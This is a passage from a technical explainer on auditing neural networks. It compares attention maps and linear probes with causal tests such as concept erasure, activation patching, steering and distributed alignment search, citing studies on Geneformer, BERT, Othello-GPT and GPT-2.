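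Geneformer's output, however, did change when Kendiukhov altered the regulatory heads. Replacing their learned attention weights with equal ones changed the output 23 times as much as doing so in the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov cites this to show that the interventions were strong enough to have an effect, but it also shows that the network uses these heads for something, even if not for predicting the results of gene experiments. At most, the masking tests show that attention at layer 13 depends little on the top-ranked heads that could influence it.

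The finding that attention adds nothing to single-gene measures does not depend on masking and has much better support. Its main weakness, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is the lack of a positive control, a realistic case in which the same procedure recovers known causal relationships.

Kendiukhov also tried to account for the value vectors by comparing the averaged value vectors that two genes receive, which lowered the AUROC to 0.587. But two genes can receive similar information from the rest of the cell without contributing anything to each other, so this result does not rule out that multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector could help.

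### Tumour maps that match gene programmes

Attention did better in a study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues, 2026) used five large image models trained on pathology slides, plus an older general-purpose network, ResNet50, to convert small patches of each slide into lists of numbers. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained a separate attention layer to combine the patches and predict genetic alterations in the tumour. The attention weights therefore show which patches that layer emphasised, not how the image models work internally.

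They then applied the trained layers to 18 other samples in which a separate technique had measured gene activity at about 69,000 spots. For each map, they compared the 10% of spots with the highest attention to the 10% with the lowest. The difference averaged 0.329 standard deviations for pathways (groups of genes that work together) and 0.055 for single genes. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a high-attention spot would have higher pathway activity than a low-attention spot about 59% of the time, and higher single-gene activity about 52% of the time.

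Srikanthan and colleagues conclude that attention follows coordinated gene programmes more than individual genes. Averaging over many genes reduces measurement noise, which could produce part of this difference. The noise reduction is unlikely to explain all of it, because groups of genes that mark particular cell types averaged only 0.068.

A map's smoothness was a poor guide to its biological content. ResNet50 produced the smoothest maps, scoring 0.595 for similarity between neighbouring spots, compared with an average of 0.464 for the pathology models. But its difference for pathways was only 0.161, compared with their average of 0.363, so a pathologist judging the maps by eye might well have preferred the least informative ones.

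The choice of image model also affected which tissue received more attention. Attention was higher in areas with high neuronal gene activity when the researchers used GigaPath (0.355) and lower in those areas when they used H-Optimus-1 (−0.200), although both models supported similar accuracy on outside patients. Comparing attention with gene activity is a better check than visual inspection because the gene measurements are independent of the images. But the researchers did not compare attention with a simple image measure, such as cell density, which might match the same gene programmes. They also did not alter any patches, and they acknowledge that attention and gene activity may be related only through the appearance of the tissue.

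### Before inferring knowledge from attention

An auditor who wants to use attention as evidence of what a network has learned should take five steps.

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones and measure the accuracy. If it hardly falls, as in the news-sorting task, the weights cannot explain much.
2. Examine heads separately and multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. This prevents a token like the full stop in "dull film." from dominating the map. In later layers, the auditor should also check what information the position holds, because it may have come from other tokens.
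3. Compare attention with the simplest measures that could produce the same pattern, using the same cases for both. Then test whether attention improves a prediction that already uses those measures.
4. If retraining is possible, repeat the analysis on networks trained from other random starting points. A pattern that appears in only one of them may be real, but it is not something the task requires a network to learn.
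5. Mask the heads in question and measure the network's own output, or another quantity that the masked heads can affect. Mask the same number of random heads from the same layers for comparison, and include a head that is already known to matter, so that a null result is informative. Without this step, the auditor can report that a concept is decodable from the attention pattern, but not that the network uses it.

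## Testing whether the network uses the concept

To test whether a network uses a concept, the auditor changes the input or the network's activations and measures the effect on the output. The simplest option is to edit the input in only one respect. For activations, erasure removes the information about a concept, patching swaps in an activation from another input, and steering adds a concept vector. It makes sense to try the tests in this order, because an edited input might occur in practice, while steering can produce activations that no real input would.

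### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A representation is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the auditor neutralises everything else. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores, where *M* is the network's performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − *M*(representation replaced) / *M*(unchanged)

sufficiency = *M*(everything else replaced) / *M*(unchanged).

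The replacement values might be zeros or averages over many inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with the score for a random set of the same number of components. They also recommend measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours, since an intervention that damages everything is poor evidence about one concept.

Redundancy can make a used concept look unused. Suppose a network stores two copies of a concept, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which are always both +1 or both −1. It answers "yes" when their sum is positive and "no" when it is negative. If the auditor sets either copy to zero, the other still produces the right answer. Each copy therefore has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, although the network adds both copies every time. Only erasing both at once destroys the answer. When erasing one representation has no effect, the network can produce the answer without that representation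 but may still use it when it is present.

### Changing the input in one respect

For an input test, the auditor makes pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest and averages the change in the network's probability for an answer:

Δ*p* = *p*(answer | edited input) − *p*(answer | original input).

Adding ink dots to pictures of skin and cutting the source tag out of horse photographs were tests of this kind. Text is harder to edit, because removing a word often changes the meaning and with it the correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process for text classifiers, from proposing shortcuts to verifying them:

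1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
3. The pipeline checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
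4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Rejected edits go back for another attempt.
5. The pipeline counts a pattern as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than a minimum amount.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to the language models BERT and RoBERTa after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first two steps produced ten patterns, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second one. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second failed for both models. The odds of a contradiction were ten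 times as high when this pattern was present (an odds ratio of 10), so an auditor who looked only at the training data would have ranked it among the patterns the models were most likely to use.

On film reviews, the pipeline found many words that predicted positive or negative sentiment, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the final step. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right outcome because sentiment words are the subject of the task and so are not shortcuts. But the test measures whether the classifier uses the words, and a sentiment classifier presumably does. The null result is more likely due to redundancy in the input, since an edit that preserves a review's sentiment has to leave or add other words that express it. The result therefore does not show that the classifier ignores the tested words.

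In the positive results, Δ*p* is an upper bound on the effect of each pattern, because an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed and the pipeline removed patterns together when they occurred together. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Comparing the edits with rewrites of similar size that leave the pattern in place would show how much of the effect comes from rewriting itself. The pipeline can also find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences of topic or style.

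A successful input test shows that the output depends on the edited property, but not which internal representation is responsible, so it cannot confirm that the network uses the representation a probe found.

### Erasing a concept

Erasure tests the probe's finding directly. If a linear probe has weights *w*, the auditor can remove the part of the activation *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

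In the toy network that computes 2*a* from (*a*, *b*), erasing the direction (0, 1) sets *b* to zero and correctly leaves the output unchanged. But this test works only if the direction is right. Erasing (0.51, 0.86), the difference of means from correlated examples, lowers the output from 2 to about 0.59 when *a* and *b* are both 1.

One projection rarely removes a concept from a real network, because a new probe can usually find it again in another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore kept training new probes and projecting out the directions they found, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They erased six linguistic properties from BERT's activations just before its word-prediction step, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random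 directions. Without erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
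| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case erasing them after the last layer would not reveal their use.

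The random control matters most in the first row. Elazar and colleagues counted grammatical relations as important to BERT, but erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. When they hid the words, as in BERT's original training, accuracy fell to 4.7% with both kinds of removal, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Hiding the words also weakened the null result for phrases. Erasing phrase starts and ends then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly.

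A second control tested whether the erasure had removed more than its target. Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the true label of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the erasure had evidently removed other information too.

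*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) made erasure results easier to interpret by choosing a task that requires the concept. To complete "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies" with "goes" instead of "go", a model has to use the fact that "boy" is singular. BERT was already known to do this well, so it must use grammatical number somewhere. If erasing the directions found by a probe doesn't reduce BERT's accuracy, either the probe found the wrong representation or the model has another copy. In other tasks, the same result might mean that the concept is irrelevant.

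Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on a linear representation of grammatical number, with separate directions for nouns and verbs. An auditor who trained a probe on verbs and then erased its directions from nouns could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use number. Information about number passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

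### Patching in an activation from another input

For patching, the auditor runs the network on a source input and a target input that should get different answers. The auditor then repeats the target run, replaces one activation with its value from the source run, and lets the later layers continue as normal. If *M* is a score that favours the source's answer, the effect is

recovery = (*M*patched − *M*target) / (*M*source − *M*target).

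A recovery of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it moved the output to the source's score. The fraction is unreliable when the two original scores are close. Patching from a different input with the same answer as the target is a useful control, since it should have little effect.

Patching can reveal a redundant representation that erasure misses. In the network with two copies of a concept, setting *a*₁ to zero had no effect because *a*₂ was enough to produce the answer. Replacing *a*₁ with its opposite value makes the sum zero, so the network can no longer produce the answer.

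Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching to study a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and treats each as a token, and it has a summary token that gathers information for the final answer. The researchers compared pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy without B.

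In early layers, as expected, copying B's activation into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty square's activation into the two-object run changed it from 2 to 1. In middle layers, copying object A's activation had the same effects, even though A was present in both images. Its activation must by then have contained some information about the rest of the picture. Yet linear probes for the total count did poorly on object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer.

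The summary token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but only patches in the final layers changed the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing information from the object tokens into the summary token. If so, a patch there has little effect because later layers overwrite it with information still held in the object tokens, and patching the summary and object tokens together would be a better test.

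The model's design explains part of the result for the final layers. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the summary token, so the object tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention step, and patching them is informative only before that step. The probes' limits may also help explain their low accuracy in the middle layers. The dataset had 1,000 images, which left about 750 training examples for activations that each contained 768 numbers, and the probes could find only linear representations. A patch transfers the whole activation, including anything the probes missed.

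The information it transferred was also incomplete. When the researchers copied the activation of a rectangle from an image of three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. They checked 20 pairs of images in one small, specialised model. This is enough to show that a probe can be accurate on activations that have little influence on the answer, and inaccurate on activations that have a strong influence, but not how often this happens in larger networks.

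A patch usually replaces the whole activation, so a positive result shows that something at that position affects the answer but does not identify the concept. Researchers can instead patch only the part of the activation that lies along a concept vector or in a learned subspace, though this introduces its own errors.

### Steering and the case of Othello-GPT

Steering adds a concept vector *v* to the activation, with a strength α that the auditor chooses:

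*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

The basic control is a random vector of the same length. The auditor should also try a range of strengths and check that the output still makes sense. Even then, a change in the output shows only that the later layers respond to this direction, not that the network normally relies on the concept. The evidence is much stronger when the auditor can use the concept to predict exactly how the output should change, as in the board game Othello, where the position determines which moves are legal.

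Each move in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because a version whose training data excluded one of the four possible opening moves still predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time.

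Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than probes on an untrained network, while nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board.

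*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can represent black on every turn. Linear probes trained on labels relative to the current player were up to 99.6% accurate.

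Nanda and colleagues also used these probes' directions to steer the model. To change a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. Without steering, the model's predictions had an average of 2.72 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves. Steering reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method. Pushing a square towards "empty" reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular board, so this is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board.

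Later work has supported the central finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the linear representation even in a one-layer version of the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that ignored all flips, to test whether they were accurate only because most squares are easy to predict. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

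But the board representation does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Steering the board representation still worked in late games, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model may both use the board to work out legal moves and have a simpler shortcut when few empty squares remain.

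*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports further signs of redundancy. Short logical rules about the board accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The researchers switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where another pattern made the move legal. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but the model usually works without them.

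The result also depends on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a finding by Vafa and coworkers about a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version could accept a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the original model can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. They leave interventions to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the model uses this information.

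### Separating examples and changing behaviour

In Othello-GPT, the direction that a probe used to read the board also worked well for steering. In larger language models, probe directions often steer poorly. A simple network shows why. Its activation is (*c* + *n*, 0.1*c*), where *c* is a concept and *n* is unrelated noise, and its output is the first number. The best probe reads the second number, which contains no noise, so its direction is (0, 1). Adding any multiple of this direction to the activation leaves the output unchanged. Steering along (1, 0) changes the output, although that direction separates the examples less well.

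*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch when a developer's instructions conflict with a user's, for example when the developer asks for JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of these conflicts. A linear probe applied just before the model began its answer predicted with 97% accuracy which side it would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style.

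The researchers then steered the model towards the developer's instructions in four kinds of conflict. They counted only coherent answers. Without this rule, one setting would have seemed to raise compliance to 27.6%, even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

| Steering direction | Coherent answers that followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Direction that separated the examples best | 15.6% |
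| Average of four probes, one per conflict | 53.0% |

Steering along the average of the four probe directions raised compliance to 39.5%, while no single probe raised it above 26% at the same strength. The average probably worked better because it kept what the four directions had in common and cancelled features specific to one conflict. It still failed in two of the eight test conditions, including one of the two JSON conditions, and the experiment covered only one model. If the auditors had steered only along the best-separating direction, they might have concluded that the model did not use the signal.

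Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a general account of when steering works. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with it. For a small step along *v*, the change in this probability is approximately

σ(*Jv*) · σ(*r*) · Corr(*r*, *Jv*).

Here *Jv* lists how much the step changes the score of each possible next token, and *r* is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the current total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 when *q* is 50% but about 0.01 when *q* is 0.01%. The third, alignment, measures whether the step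 favours the concept's tokens over others.

Across 50 concepts and four language models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could suppress it. These factors also varied with the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a small step along the direction for "green" was estimated to affect the next word 3.2 times as much when applied at the word "green" as when applied at the end. A failed steering test on one prompt or at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

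Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to the directions with the highest capacity. Their accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but their steering scores, which combined concept expression with fluency, rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often steered as well as the simple difference of means.

The difference of means is not always the better choice for steering. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who shared something they had made and wanted recognition. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations classified whether a sender wanted recognition or criticism with 100% accuracy, yet the model's replies complied with a wish for recognition only 65% of the time. Steering with the difference of means at the layer where the probe was most accurate did not raise this rate, but steering with the weights of a logistic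 regression at a later layer raised it to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the method, so the experiment does not show which was responsible.

The effect of steering can depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that nonlinear probes could recover facts from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, where steering had no effect. Steering worked in late layers, where the model's output step could already decode the answer from the activation. How well the output step could decode the answer predicted the strength of steering across 24 groups of concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

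This helps anyone who wants to control a model, but it makes late-layer steering weaker evidence for an audit. If the output step translates a direction into "Paris", adding enough of that direction will make the model write "Paris", whether or not the model used that direction to work out its answer.

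## When the test of use is itself misleading

An auditor can test for use by patching or steering along a direction that a probe has found. An auditor can also guess which algorithm the network follows, then use training to search for the part of the activation that plays each role in it. This search can find representations that probes miss. But it picks directions because they change the output, so a changed output is weaker evidence that the network normally uses them.

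### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction treats a simple algorithm as a correct description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. A common test sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store, then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The early language model GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". One candidate algorithm records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the name in the other position. John, the repeated name, came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary".

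To test this algorithm, the auditor takes a source sentence in which the repeated name came first. Copying that value into the algorithm's run on the target sentence changes its answer to "John". If the network works the same way, patching the corresponding part of its activation should also change its answer to "John". Interchange accuracy measures how often the two agree:

interchange accuracy = (pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all pairs).

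*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and the network. Muratore and Mathis point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) that the score depends only on the algorithm's answers and not on its inner steps, so two algorithms that give the same answers in these tests get the same score.

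Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the patched activation is

*h*′ = *h*target + (*v*·*h*source − *v*·*h*target) *v*.

The search adjusts *v* to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. It can learn several directions at once. The original method requires the number of directions to be set in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant that learns this number.

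*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and reported perfect matches for two variables, one for whether two inputs were equal and one for whether one word entailed another. But the entailment representation consisted of smaller representations of the individual words. A perfect match therefore does not show that the network stores the variable as a single unit.

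### Pathways that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. In their example, a network turns an input *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes the output

0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*.

The third number carries the input to the output. The first number also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

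Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds (2, 2, 0) to the target's activation, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second patch produces the same output but leaves the third number unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first number and uses it to change the second, which the network never does by itself.

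Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in two places at layer 8. The first was the hidden activation of the feed-forward step, which an earlier analysis had found did not contribute significantly to this task. The second was the running list of numbers that each layer adds to. The second column of the table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name the patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

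| Part patched | Preference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The third row shows their test for the problem. The feed-forward activation has 3,072 numbers, which the next weights reduce to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. If the network uses the direction, removing the part that lies in those dimensions should make little difference, but here it removed most of the effect.

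*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test can reject a correct direction. In the small example, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation does not rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output reaches 5, but the misleading direction also passes the test, because a single output number depends on only one direction. The small example therefore cannot settle whether the test works in GPT-2, where the feed-forward step outputs 768 numbers.

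Wu and colleagues also argue that the small network can equally well be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, where two copies of the input cancel and one remains. On this view, the patch reveals a real copy by changing it without changing the copy that cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, but they find it implausible that language models contain such cancelling copies in every feed-forward step between two communicating parts.

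The reply's strongest point is that the GPT-2 effect is small. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find anything. The preference score can fall by half when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended that score by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with such an effect could together change the answer. Whichever side is right about the score, patching the whole feed-forward activation did not weaken the preference at all, so an auditor has no good evidence that this step normally carries the name's position to the output.

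### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS normally looks for directions, which limits it to linear representations. A more flexible version passes the source and target activations through a reversible non-linear function, swaps some of the resulting numbers and converts the result back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

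- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If an activation identifies its input, the function can compute the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network does. It can then choose an activation that leads to the required answer.

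Sutter and colleagues found the same result even when the last assumption failed, in networks that could not do the task. They matched the name-position algorithm to several smaller Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

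Restricting the test to linear maps restored much of its value. Their accuracy rose with the model's performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps showed that information became harder to manipulate in the third layer, while non-linear maps did well at every layer. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task. They also miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

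Testing on new examples is another safeguard. The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a search can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

### Activations outside the normal range

Even a simple patch can create an activation that no input would produce. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching single entries can push activations outside their natural range for almost any shape of that range. The paper also measures the shifts that three common methods cause in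 real models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

The shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the later layers don't respond to it, or if they respond only to whether a number is positive and the patch changes its size but not its sign. It could still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, where it may change the computation before its effect disappears.

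A shift is harmful when it switches on something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, where the network chooses class A if their sum is positive. Natural class A inputs switch on the first or second unit, and class B inputs switch on none. Adding the difference between the class means to two class B activations raises their scores from 0 to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network now assigns both to class A. The increase to 0.25 comes through the first unit, as it could for a natural input. The increase to 0.5 comes entirely through the third unit, which no natural input in the example switches on. An auditor who checked only the network's answers would count both as successes.

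A harmful shift can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a number from the context adds to the score for a third class, C. When that number is 0.9, the network assigns the first patched activation to class C, although it would not assign any of the natural activations to that class.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with an extra penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data, training on a modified penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on held-out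 groups of classes. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching a learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example from the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which judged film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". They patched the final layer's activation at the last word. Everything that affects the answer passes through this activation, so patching all of it has the same effect as replacing the review. Patching a single direction learned by DAS had 2.98 times that effect.

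This is possible because the rest of the activation can change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the output is their sum, and the source differs from the target by (1, 0). The table splits this difference into the part along a direction *v* = (0.92, 0.38) and the remainder.

| Part of the difference patched | Change in activation | Change in output |
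|---|---|---|
| Along *v* | (0.85, 0.35) | +1.21 |
| The remainder | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | +1 |

The source and target have the same second number, but patching along *v* raises it by 0.35. Patching the remainder would lower it by the same amount. Patching along *v* has a larger effect than patching the whole activation because it leaves out this correction, not because *v* isolates the concept better.

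Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up in this way whenever the output is approximately linear over the range of the patch. If all the input pairs share one output direction, the largest effect that a single direction can have, relative to the whole activation, is

½ · (1 + 1/cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction to which the output responds. The angle is 45° in the example, which gives 1.21. In real models the median was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives about 3.3.

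A direction that the network does use can also have a larger effect than the whole activation, if other parts of the activation partly cancel it. If a network computes 2*a* − *b* and the source raises both numbers from −1 to 1, patching *a* alone changes the output by 4, while patching both changes it by only 2 because *b* offsets part of the change. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentence pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The learned directions still had median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model.

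Most of the excess came from the training objective. DAS usually rewards a higher probability for the source's answer, so the score keeps improving as the effect grows. Across 14 models, directions trained this way exceeded the whole-activation effect at the final layer in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where the researchers had found that some direction could. When they trained from the same starting points with an objective that penalised the squared difference from the whole-activation effect, the median result was within 3.0% of that effect. Because the new objective rewards matching the effect's size, a match does not by itself show that the direction represents the concept.

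In six smaller models, patching a direction learned with the usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In the film review, patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 had 0.09 times the effect of replacing the review, while patching only the learned direction had 0.86 times that effect. Patching the learned direction increased the attention from the last word to "cherished". When the researchers held the attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell to 0.09. Across all the sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the learned directions' excess over the whole-activation effect, but only 10% of the whole-activation effect itself.

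Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation measures the size of the effect, so it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction had exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass this test. In GPT-2's running list, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), although further experiments supported the view that it faithfully represents the name's position.

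### Erasure that removes too little or too much

Erasure can fail by leaving the concept in place or by damaging other information. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both failures with separate validation probes. They trained these probes on data in which the target concept was independent of the other property being measured, to avoid the errors that correlated features cause in probes.

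Completeness measures how far an intervention achieves its aim. For a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, let *p* be the validation probe's probability for one of them after the intervention:

completeness of erasure = 1 − 2·|*p* − ½|

completeness of replacement = *p*(new value).

Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the probe's prediction for another property to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that changes nothing does not get a high reliability score just for being perfectly selective.

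Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT's choice of a singular or plural verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of a noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table shows results for four of the methods at the final layer.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure by repeated projection (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
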